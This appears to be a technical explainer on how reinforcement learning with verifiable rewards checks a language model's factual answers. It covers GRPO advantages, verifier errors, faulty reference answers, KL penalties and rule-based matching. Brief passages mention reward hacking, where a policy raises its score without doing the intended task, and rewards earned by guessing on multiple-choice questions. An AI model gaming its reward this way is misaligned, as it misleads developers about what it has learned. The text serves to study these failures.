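# How reinforcement learning judges whether a language model's answers are factually correct: references, rules and judges

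## How a correctness check enters reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models that have already learned to write by predicting text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule for producing answers to prompts.

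In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Where a program can check the answer, many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which computes the reward from the check itself. The program compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer and rewards a match. The check is the reward's only source of information about truth, so a mistake in the check becomes a mistake in the training signal.

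### One question through the loop

Suppose a training set contains the question "Who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*?" with the stored reference answer "George Eliot". One training step goes like this:

1. The policy samples several responses to the prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the responses differ. Here there are four, and after some reasoning they end in "Mary Ann Evans", "Charlotte Brontë", "Jane Austen" and "Elizabeth Gaskell".
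2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and sets the reasoning aside.
3. A verifier compares each extracted answer with the reference answer. The verifier is either hand-written code or another language model, and it follows grading rules that state what counts as a match.
4. The comparison yields a verdict on each answer: correct or incorrect.
5. A reward function turns the verdict into a number, usually 1 or 0.
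6. The training algorithm updates the policy.

George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so the first response is right, and a verifier whose grading rules allow pen names accepts it.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) splits a response into a reasoning trace $z$ and a final answer $y$, and defines the reward as 1 if $y \equiv y^*$ and 0 otherwise, where $y^*$ is the reference answer. The reward does not depend on $z$, so a response that reaches the right answer by muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons well. Most of the practical difficulty is in judging the equivalence $\equiv$, which means deciding when two strings of text give the same answer.

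The reward can also include terms unrelated to truth. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to put the final answer between a pair of tags, which makes the answer easy to extract. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company also rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in separate tags, and gave this format reward the same weight as the accuracy reward.

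### From verdicts to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy already answers a question correctly every time, one more correct answer is no reason to change anything. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than one would expect for that prompt. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and uses the average reward of the sampled group instead. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

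$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

The four answers about *Middlemarch* have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether the standard deviation divides by $G$ or by $G-1$. With $G-1$ the values are +1.5 and −0.5, and nothing else in the example changes.)

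GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that response. The update makes the tokens of the "Mary Ann Evans" response more probable, including the reasoning before the name, and the tokens of the other three responses less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers get the same reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question when it trained R1-Zero. If the verifier accepts exactly one of the 16, that answer's advantage is about +3.87, more than twice the value in the group of four. The paper also finds a length bias. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong answer is penalized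 less per token than a short one. The paper's proposed variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by standard deviation and response length. Setting aside answers such as "I don't know", the difficulty bias matters more for a factual check, because a lone accepted answer to a hard question is strongly reinforced whether or not the verifier was right to accept it.

Now suppose the verifier compares strings and has no list of pen names. "Mary Ann Evans" does not match "George Eliot", so all four rewards are 0. Each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of the formula is 0 for every answer. The standard deviation is also 0, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by 0. All four advantages are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from this prompt, although one of its answers was right.

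Some training recipes discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The filter uses the verifier's verdicts, so it would discard the *Middlemarch* group, treating its question as one the policy cannot yet answer.

A wrong acceptance does more direct damage in this example. If the verifier rejected Evans and accepted Brontë, Brontë would get the advantage of +1.73, and the update would lower the probability of the true answer along with that of the two other false ones.

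### Counting a verifier's errors

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, like "Mary Ann Evans" above. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. To measure either, someone has to establish the truth independently, usually by having people label a sample of answers. Invented counts for 1,000 answers might look like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
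|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 450 | 50 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Answer is wrong | 10 (false positives) | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 450 of 460, or about 98%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 450 of 500, or 90%.

Precision depends on how often the policy answers correctly, as well as on the verifier. The same verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. On harder questions, where only 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 45 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, and its precision falls to about 70%. Precision measured on easy questions can therefore overstate a verifier's precision on hard ones.

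Real verifiers differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, report that rule-based checkers on mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so at worst they reject about two-thirds of correct answers.

### Two meanings of "reference policy"

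Grading rules determine whether an answer passes as factually correct. They set how a verifier compares the answer with its reference, including whether a pen name counts, whether a surname is enough, and how far off a date may be. In ordinary English, "reference policy" could also name these rules, but "grading rules" is clearer.

In reinforcement learning the phrase has a different and well-established meaning. It refers to a copy of the language model, usually frozen at the start of training, from which the policy must not drift too far. "Reference model" is the less confusing term. *DeepSeekMath* uses it and notes that the copy is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage of training on example answers. The reference model enters through a penalty on the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state an objective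 equivalent to this line:

$$\text{maximise over } \theta: \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $x$ is a training prompt and $y$ is a response that the policy samples. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a common estimate of the penalty for a single token, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and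 the reference model gives it 0.4, the difference is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\beta = 0.001$, DeepSeek's setting for R1-Zero, the estimated penalty for that token is about 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Such penalties can add up over thousands of tokens.

The reference model has no answer key, so if it gives "Charlotte Brontë" a high probability, the penalty pulls the policy towards that answer whether or not it is correct. The derivation in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that the penalty adds its own term to the update, so the pull continues even when every advantage is 0. The policy can therefore still move slightly back towards the older model's probabilities in the group where the verifier rejected all four answers. The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps.

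Researchers disagree about whether RLVR needs the penalty. Its original purpose was to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, which is accurate only on text resembling its training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based verifier's accuracy does not depend on such a resemblance, and sets $\beta$ to 0, which also saves the memory a second model would occupy. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

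Some evidence supports keeping the penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of the response, with errors rising during training. Those experiments trained models from scratch and penalised distance from the model that had generated the latest answers, so they support keeping a model close to a recent version of itself, though not necessarily to a frozen original. The argument for dropping the penalty also assumes that the verifier stays accurate however the policy changes, and the recall figures above give little support to that assumption. Chen and colleagues, who train for factual accuracy, keep the penalty because it helps preserve the probability of correct answers that the model could already give.

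### Why programs replaced learned reward models

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented language models. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They did not claim the idea was wholly new, since earlier work had trained on answer matching for mathematics alone. They trained with PPO on 29,946 prompts, which combined school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. For the school problems (the GSM8K dataset), the verifier extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the stored answer.

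Lambert and colleagues also tested adding a reward model's score to the verdict. The verdict alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the added scores seemed to introduce noise. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, went from 29.3 to 29.1. None of the three prompt sets was designed to train factual recall, so the flat PopQA result is unsurprising, and the experiments that gave RLVR its name are weak evidence about factual knowledge.

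DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that the policy raises the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take more computation and complicate the process. A comparison with a stored answer gives no credit for length or a confident tone, which removes some of the easiest ways to inflate a score. With this kind of reward, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

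DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from the programmatic check because their correctness is hard to determine. It placed factual question answering in the same "general" category as creative writing and role-play, and for that category *DeepSeek-R1* reports rewards from learned preference models instead. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that training on them for longer may lead to reward hacking.

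### A name and a biography

A question like the one about *Middlemarch* suits a programmatic check because the response ends in one short answer, which a program can compare with the dataset's single reference. However, answers in words are harder to check this way than numbers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, on several types of short answer and found that it was 83.6% accurate on numbers and 8.6% accurate on free-form strings. Half of the answers in that test were correct, so rejecting everything would have scored 50%, and the lower figure probably includes cases in which the tool returned no usable verdict. The benchmark excludes open-ended prompts.

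When the prompt asks for a biography of George Eliot instead, the check can't compare the response with a stored text, because two accurate biographies may have hardly a sentence in common. It has to find the separate factual claims in the response, find evidence on each, judge each claim against that evidence, and combine the judgements into one reward. Chen and colleagues evaluate long answers in roughly this way. One language model splits the response into atomic claims, which are short statements that can stand alone, and another decides whether retrieved passages support them. Before they trained the model Qwen3-8B, 61.9% of the claims in its long answers were incorrect by this measure. A typical response therefore mixed true and false statements, so a single label of "correct" or "incorrect" would have described it poorly.

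Errors also accumulate over a long answer. If a biography contains 20 claims and the verifier judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it judges all 20 correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, compared with 95% for the single name. Some of the biography's true claims may also be missing from the documents that the verifier retrieves, and it could not confirm those claims from the documents even if it made no errors.

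## Where reference answers come from and when they are wrong

In the *Middlemarch* example, the stored answer was correct, so only the comparison could fail. But someone has to write each reference answer and can make mistakes. If the reference is wrong, a verifier will still reward the wrong response, even if it compares the two perfectly.

### What makes a factual question checkable

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a test set of 4,326 short factual questions. It is meant for evaluation, not training, but the properties that make its answers easy to grade would also make them easy to reward. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules that OpenAI gave its annotators.

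Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not allowed, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right, so the annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company". "When" had to become "what year" or "what date". The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season, since the partner may change in the next one. Annotators could not add "as of 2023" to a question, because OpenAI thought this would make the dataset contrived.

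The annotator had to link to a web page supporting the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites.

To estimate how many errors were left, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third annotator's. The other 28 were caused by problems in the data, which gives an error rate of about 3%. That figure counts only problems that led to a disagreement. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and if a Wikipedia article is wrong, three annotators who rely on it will give the same wrong answer.

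Researchers at Google later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They removed most of the others to reduce repetition or balance the set, not because they were wrong (119 of the originals asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded). But when they compared sources for the 1,218 questions still left at one stage, they dropped 145, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This share is probably so far above 3% partly because they had been favouring questions that three leading models all got wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong when the reference is wrong, so choosing questions that models seem to fail also tends to select bad references.

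Haas and colleagues also changed how precise the references were. Some stored dates were more or less specific than the question required. For numbers, they added an acceptable range to the reference, with no tolerance for small counts, about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.) But the ranges also allow imprecise answers to questions that ask for an exact number. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The recorded figure is 2,111,578 and the acceptable range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so in training, a policy that answered 2.2 million would get the full reward.

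### Lists of accepted names

An older way to make answers checkable is to store several correct strings for each question. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 96,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for such answers the scoring program also accepted Wikipedia's alternative names. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 aliases per answer. A list that included "Mary Ann Evans" would have fixed the *Middlemarch* example without using a language model as a judge.

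Alias lists work for things that have names, but TriviaQA's numerical and free-text answers had only one stored string each. Lists can also be incomplete. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. In three, the stored answer was incorrect, and in another three, the model's answer was valid but missing from the stored answers. Another 12 were partly correct, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

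The model in that test was right only about 40% of the time, so most of its rejections were deserved, and only six in 100 were due to faults in the key. Since about 60% of its answers were rejected, those faults affected about 3.6% of all questions. If they still affected 3.6% of questions for a model with only 10% of its answers rejected, they would account for more than a third of that model's apparent errors.

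### Making a training set checkable

Training requires far more questions than a careful team of annotators can write, so developers usually start with existing material and adapt it so that a program can check the answers.

The simplest method is to discard questions with long answers. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) kept an open-ended question only if its reference answer had ten words or fewer. Some of their questions had no reference answer because a language model had written them. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve each of these several times and used its most common answer as the reference. If that answer is wrong, training will reward the model for repeating it.

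Another method changes the question so that the answer takes a simpler form. To make every answer an integer, *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, used a language model to rewrite questions. Where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. An answer of $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$ becomes 10, which is easy to compare. The sum loses some information, so a policy that wrongly arrives at $(2+\sqrt{5})/3$ also reports 10 and gets the reward. Dates and counts can be treated as integers too, but a person's name has no comparable conversion.

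Multiple choice works for names as well, since the program only has to compare a letter. The drawback is guessing. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends at the right option:

$$\Pr[\text{right option} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the chance that the model picks the right option for some other reason, such as the wrong options being obviously silly. A pure guesser has $\lambda = 1$, so it earns the reward 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten.

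If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, an average of four responses in a GRPO group of 16 will be rewarded. The chance that at least one is rewarded is $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or about 99%. If exactly four are rewarded, each gets an advantage of +1.73 however poor its reasoning, the same as the correct answer in the *Middlemarch* group.

Adding options helps less when the wrong ones are implausible. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, flawed reasoning succeeds 42.5% of the time with four options and 35% with ten. If more plausible wrong answers reduce $s$ to 0.1, it succeeds only 17.5% of the time with four options.

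Guo and colleagues got results consistent with this when they trained two small models on two-option versions of an exam benchmark and tested them on the ten-option version. When the training questions paired the correct answer with the weakest wrong option, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4%. With the strongest wrong option, the scores were 47.0% and 53.2%. A randomly chosen wrong option did almost as well, at 46.7% and 52.4%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding very weak options.

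Other developers avoid the problem by removing the options. *FEVO* (2025), a training recipe for financial reasoning, turns choice questions into open-ended ones because a model can earn reward by guessing from a small set of possible answers. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) did the same to 638,000 Chinese college-level exam questions. Some questions, such as those that ask "which of the following", make no sense without their options, and Akter and colleagues discarded them.

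Open-ended prompts can also be converted to multiple choice. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the policy two responses to a prompt and has it choose the better one. A rule can check the chosen letter, but a random guess is right half the time, and the better response may not be the more accurate one.

### What the selection leaves out

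All this selection favours certain kinds of fact. In SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates and 24.1% are people. Su and colleagues analysed real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single numerical term as the answer. The reference answers in their school mathematics data averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the level, so a ten-word limit would probably exclude many of them.

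Rules that require short answers exclude explanations. "Why did Mary Ann Evans publish under a man's name?" has a factual answer, but it doesn't fit in a short string. The rules also exclude facts that change, such as the current holder of an office, unless the question fixes a date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, therefore allows "Who was the US president in 1995?" Its recall test also excludes questions whose answers Wikipedia doesn't support. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions, 30% of those left at that stage, because the publishers of the supporting pages restrict how AI companies' crawlers may use them.

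A policy trained only on questions that pass such filters gets no direct signal about questions that fail them. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers that contain many facts.

### Five ways a reference can fail

Even a question that passes these filters can have a bad reference, and the table gives one case of each kind. The incomplete, ambiguous and contested cases are based on problems that Wei and colleagues found in SimpleQA. The out-of-date case is based on their rules for writing questions. The stored answers are illustrative.

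| Fault | Question | Stored answer | Correct or defensible answer that gets no reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | In what year was George Eliot born? | 1820 | 1819 | Check the reference against sources |
| Incomplete | In which year did the Pacific National Exhibition show John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce? | 2014 | 2015 (it appeared in both years) | Store every correct answer |
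| Out of date | Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Her partner in an earlier season | Her partner in the latest season | Name the season in the question |
| Ambiguous | How far apart are these two cities? | The driving distance | The flying distance | Say which distance is meant |
| Contested | When did Richard Nixon retire from the US Naval Reserve? | The date on one reputable site | The date on another | Drop the question, or state which source decides |

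Simple slips like the one in the first row are easy to make. In the check of SimpleQA, six of the third annotator's 1,000 answers contradicted the source the annotator had cited.

Each of these faults leads to a different mistake in training. With a wrong reference, the policy learns a falsehood. An incomplete reference can reward one true answer and penalize another in the same group, so the policy becomes more certain of 2014 than it should be. An out-of-date reference does most harm to a policy that has learned from newer text, because its up-to-date answer gets no reward. With an ambiguous question, the policy can only learn which reading the question-writer had in mind. The reward curve doesn't reveal any of these faults, because it rises as the policy learns to match the references, right or wrong.

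### Who settles a contested fact

At present, whoever builds the dataset chooses the references. TriviaQA took its answers from quiz enthusiasts, and OpenAI's annotators wrote SimpleQA's answers under OpenAI's rules. Haas and colleagues resolved the conflicts in Google's version themselves, and removed questions for which the sources gave different answers. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a training set with no contested questions gives the policy no practice in reporting that sources disagree. If the set keeps the Nixon question with one stored date, the reward favours committing to that date over mentioning both.

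One alternative is a common standard set by a body outside any single developer. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes both truthfulness standards for AI systems and institutions to judge whether systems meet them. The proposal covers what AI systems tell people, but its arguments largely apply to answer keys too.

A shared set of reference answers would make models easier to compare and let developers split the cost of expert checking. Developers would also find it harder to settle disputed questions in their own favour, and each correction would reach everyone who uses the set.

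But an uncorrected error would also reach everyone. A single key would remove one way of noticing errors, since a disagreement between keys kept by separate groups is a sign that something needs checking. The body that keeps the key would also be an attractive target for political interests, and Evans and colleagues themselves warn that such interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. Some disputes, such as those over borders or the definition of unemployment, persist because the parties use different criteria, and a central ruling would hide that difference without resolving it.

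A central standard is therefore easier to justify for plain mistakes than for contested facts, where people most want a ruling. Even plain mistakes may not need a central body. Google's researchers could correct OpenAI's questions because OpenAI had published them with their sources. For contested facts, a dataset can include the source in the question ("According to the Naval Reserve's records, when did Nixon retire?"). The question then has one answer, but it tests knowledge of the records, which may be wrong.

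### What wrong labels do to training

Several studies in 2025 suggested that wrong references hardly matter. Shao and colleagues reported that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model trained on entirely incorrect labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. If that were generally true, carefully checking references would waste money. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examines the labels used in that experiment.

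Shao and colleagues made their wrong labels by having the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer a set of mathematics problems and keeping the answers that didn't match the reference. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases the checking program had failed to match two versions of the same answer written in different notation.

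They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer to each problem, a rule-based checker compared the "wrong" label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the rules had failed to match. Zhu and Kang reviewed 100 of GPT-5's decisions at a time and revised its instructions when they found errors, until a fresh sample of 100 contained none. The process removed 16.4% of the labels because they were correct, and incomplete references affected 9.0% of the original set. That left 12,769 problems whose labels were wrong according to the pipeline.

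The 16.4% is an estimate. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some false answers as correct, which would have removed labels that were wrong. The pipeline may also have missed some correct labels, because if only 16.4% were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time. Any correct labels it left in would make the measured damage too small.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned-up set of wrong labels and compared it with the same model trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random integers as labels made the model less accurate than it was before training.

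Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of error. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. When a model was allowed several attempts at a problem and had to solve it only once, training on wrong labels left it up to 6.1 points worse than before training.

This is partly because the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, which it already gave a high probability and could match easily. Its average reward was 149% higher with these labels than with the correct ones, while the variety of its answers declined faster. A developer watching only the reward would have preferred the run with wrong labels. References taken from a model's majority vote, like some of Akter and colleagues', could produce a similar effect, since their errors are also answers that a model is likely to give. Widely repeated misconceptions might do the same in factual training,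 although Zhu and Kang didn't test factual questions.

Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of the training algorithm with half of the labels wrong. None improved on plain GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. One variant, PGFC, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. But PGFC assumes that errors are random, whereas a wrong label makes the verifier reject the same correct answer every time the question comes up. That difference may also explain why some of the studies surveyed by Gupta and Joshi found that random errors in the reward did much less harm.

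To study errors made by people, Zhu and Kang used Text2SQL, a task in which a model translates a question in ordinary language into a database query. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One author proposed a correction to each faulty example and another checked it, and they repeated this until the check passed. A third author settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. This is far above SimpleQA's 3%, probably in part because questions about a database are often ambiguous and the right query depends on details of the data.

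They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original examples and on the corrected ones, and tested them on questions whose references had also been corrected. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with the original ones. PGFC, with its label error rate set to 62%, did not consistently outperform GRPO on the original examples.

Re-checking worked because it added information that the algorithms didn't have. Knowing that 62% of the labels are wrong doesn't reveal which ones are wrong or what the right answers are. With only that figure, an algorithm can at best give every label less weight, whereas correcting a label makes a misleading example useful.

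The same remedy can be used for factual questions, but the references have to be checked against sources, because a language model asked to list all the correct answers from memory may repeat the misconception that produced the bad reference. Haas and colleagues used models with web search together with the original source pages. Starting with questions where the policy keeps giving the same rejected answer would take little effort and could find missing aliases and outdated references. It would miss wrong references that match the policy's own answers, which are the errors that Zhu and Kang's model learned most easily.

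## Comparing an answer with its reference by rule

Even when the reference answer is correct, the verifier has to check whether the policy's answer means the same thing. The verifiers that need the least compute do this with hand-written code. The code is fast and always returns the same verdict for the same pair of strings, but it handles only the kinds of variation its author planned for.

### From response to verdict

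A fairly complete rule-based verifier works like this:

```
verify(response, references, kind, tolerance):
    answer = last boxed or tagged answer in response
    if there is none:                         return FORMAT FAILURE

    for each ref in references:               # stored answer and its aliases
        a, r = normalise(answer), normalise(ref)
        if a and r are the same string:       return CORRECT
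        if kind is mathematical:
            if both convert to numbers
               and |a - r| <= tolerance * |r|: return CORRECT
            if both parse as expressions
               and simplify(a - r) is 0:       return CORRECT

    if a parser crashed or ran out of time:   return NO VERDICT
    return INCORRECT
```

Few real verifiers include every step, and those for factual questions usually stop after comparing strings.

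Extraction relies on the policy marking its final answer as the prompt specifies, either in a box (a LaTeX command that draws a frame) or between a pair of tags. *R1-Searcher* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, uses one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. A response with no marked answer gets no credit for correctness, even if its last sentence contains the right name. Looser extraction causes other errors. Lambert and colleagues' rule of taking the last number would extract 9 instead of 12 from "She has 12 apples, 3 more than Tom's 9". Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

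Some developers add a separate reward for following the format, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This reward seems to matter less with models that already follow instructions. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, left it out because their model already kept to the required structure, and Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found such rewards unnecessary. One reason may be that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so a fixed bonus cancels out once every response in the group follows the format.

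Normalisation follows extraction and removes differences that shouldn't affect the verdict. For factual answers, many projects use the rules from the scoring script of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The script converts the text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. Normalisers for mathematics may also remove units and convert different LaTeX commands for the same symbol into one.

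Each of these rules can erase a difference that matters. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5 million" into "15 million", so an answer can be wrong by a factor of ten and still pass. Deleting articles reduces "hepatitis A" to "hepatitis", so the vaguer answer gets full credit.

### A fraction and a name

Suppose a question asks for a probability, the reference is 1/3, and the response ends with 12/36 in a box. Extraction finds 12/36. Normalisation may convert LaTeX's fraction command to a slash, but "12/36" and "1/3" are still different strings. At the numeric step, a converter that carries out divisions gets 0.333… for both and accepts the answer. A converter that reads only decimals can't read either string, so the program moves on to the symbolic step, which subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result to 0, and accepts the answer. If the question had asked for a fraction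 in lowest terms, accepting 12/36 would be a mistake, but the program couldn't detect it because it compares only values.

Real verifiers disagree on this example. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four on 2,062 unreduced fractions. The popular library math-verify accepted all the fractions when set to read LaTeX and rejected them all when set to read plain expressions. A string normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code also rejected them all. The fourth verifier, which tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn, failed to parse them and returned no verdict. A training loop needs a number for every response, so if its code scores a parsing failure as 0, the failure has the same effect as a rejection.

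Suppose the question is "Who wrote *War and Peace*?" and the reference is "Leo Tolstoy". Three responses put these answers between the required tags: "Count Leo Tolstoy", "Leo Nikolayevich Tolstoy" and "Lev Tolstoi". The first adds his title, the second adds his patronymic (a middle name formed from the father's name), and the third uses the Russian form of his first name and another spelling of his surname. Extraction works for all three. Normalisation only lowercases them, and none of the results exactly matches "leo tolstoy". The numeric and symbolic steps don't apply to names. The verifier therefore rejects all three correct answers unless the reference lists them as aliases.

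More normalisation would help with some of them but cause other errors. A rule that deletes titles would fix "Count Leo Tolstoy", but it would reduce the television series *Doctor Who* to "who" and the musician Prince to an empty string. A rule that tolerates one changed letter would match "Tolstoi" with "Tolstoy", but also "Manet" with "Monet". No general rule can separate harmless spelling differences from important ones, because that depends on whether the two spellings refer to different people.

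### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

Numeric comparison needs a tolerance because decimals are often rounded. A common choice is a relative tolerance, which accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ when

$$|a - r| \le \tau \, |r|$$

With $\tau = 0.0001$ and $r = 10{,}000$, the allowed difference is $0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1$, so the verifier accepts 10,001. An answer that is too large by one passes whenever $1 \le \tau r$, so it passes for any reference of at least $1/\tau = 10{,}000$.

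Xin found this pattern in the verifier that tries three comparisons in turn. Of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it returned a verdict on, it rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16% averages a rate of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer.

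The same tolerance can also be too strict. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about how long two workers need to finish a job together if one takes 12 days alone and the other 14. The exact answer is 84/13 days, or about 6.4615, but the stored reference is 6.46. The relative difference is about 0.00024, more than twice the tolerance of $\tau = 0.0001$, so a numeric check would reject the exact answer, although it accepts a miscount of 10,001.

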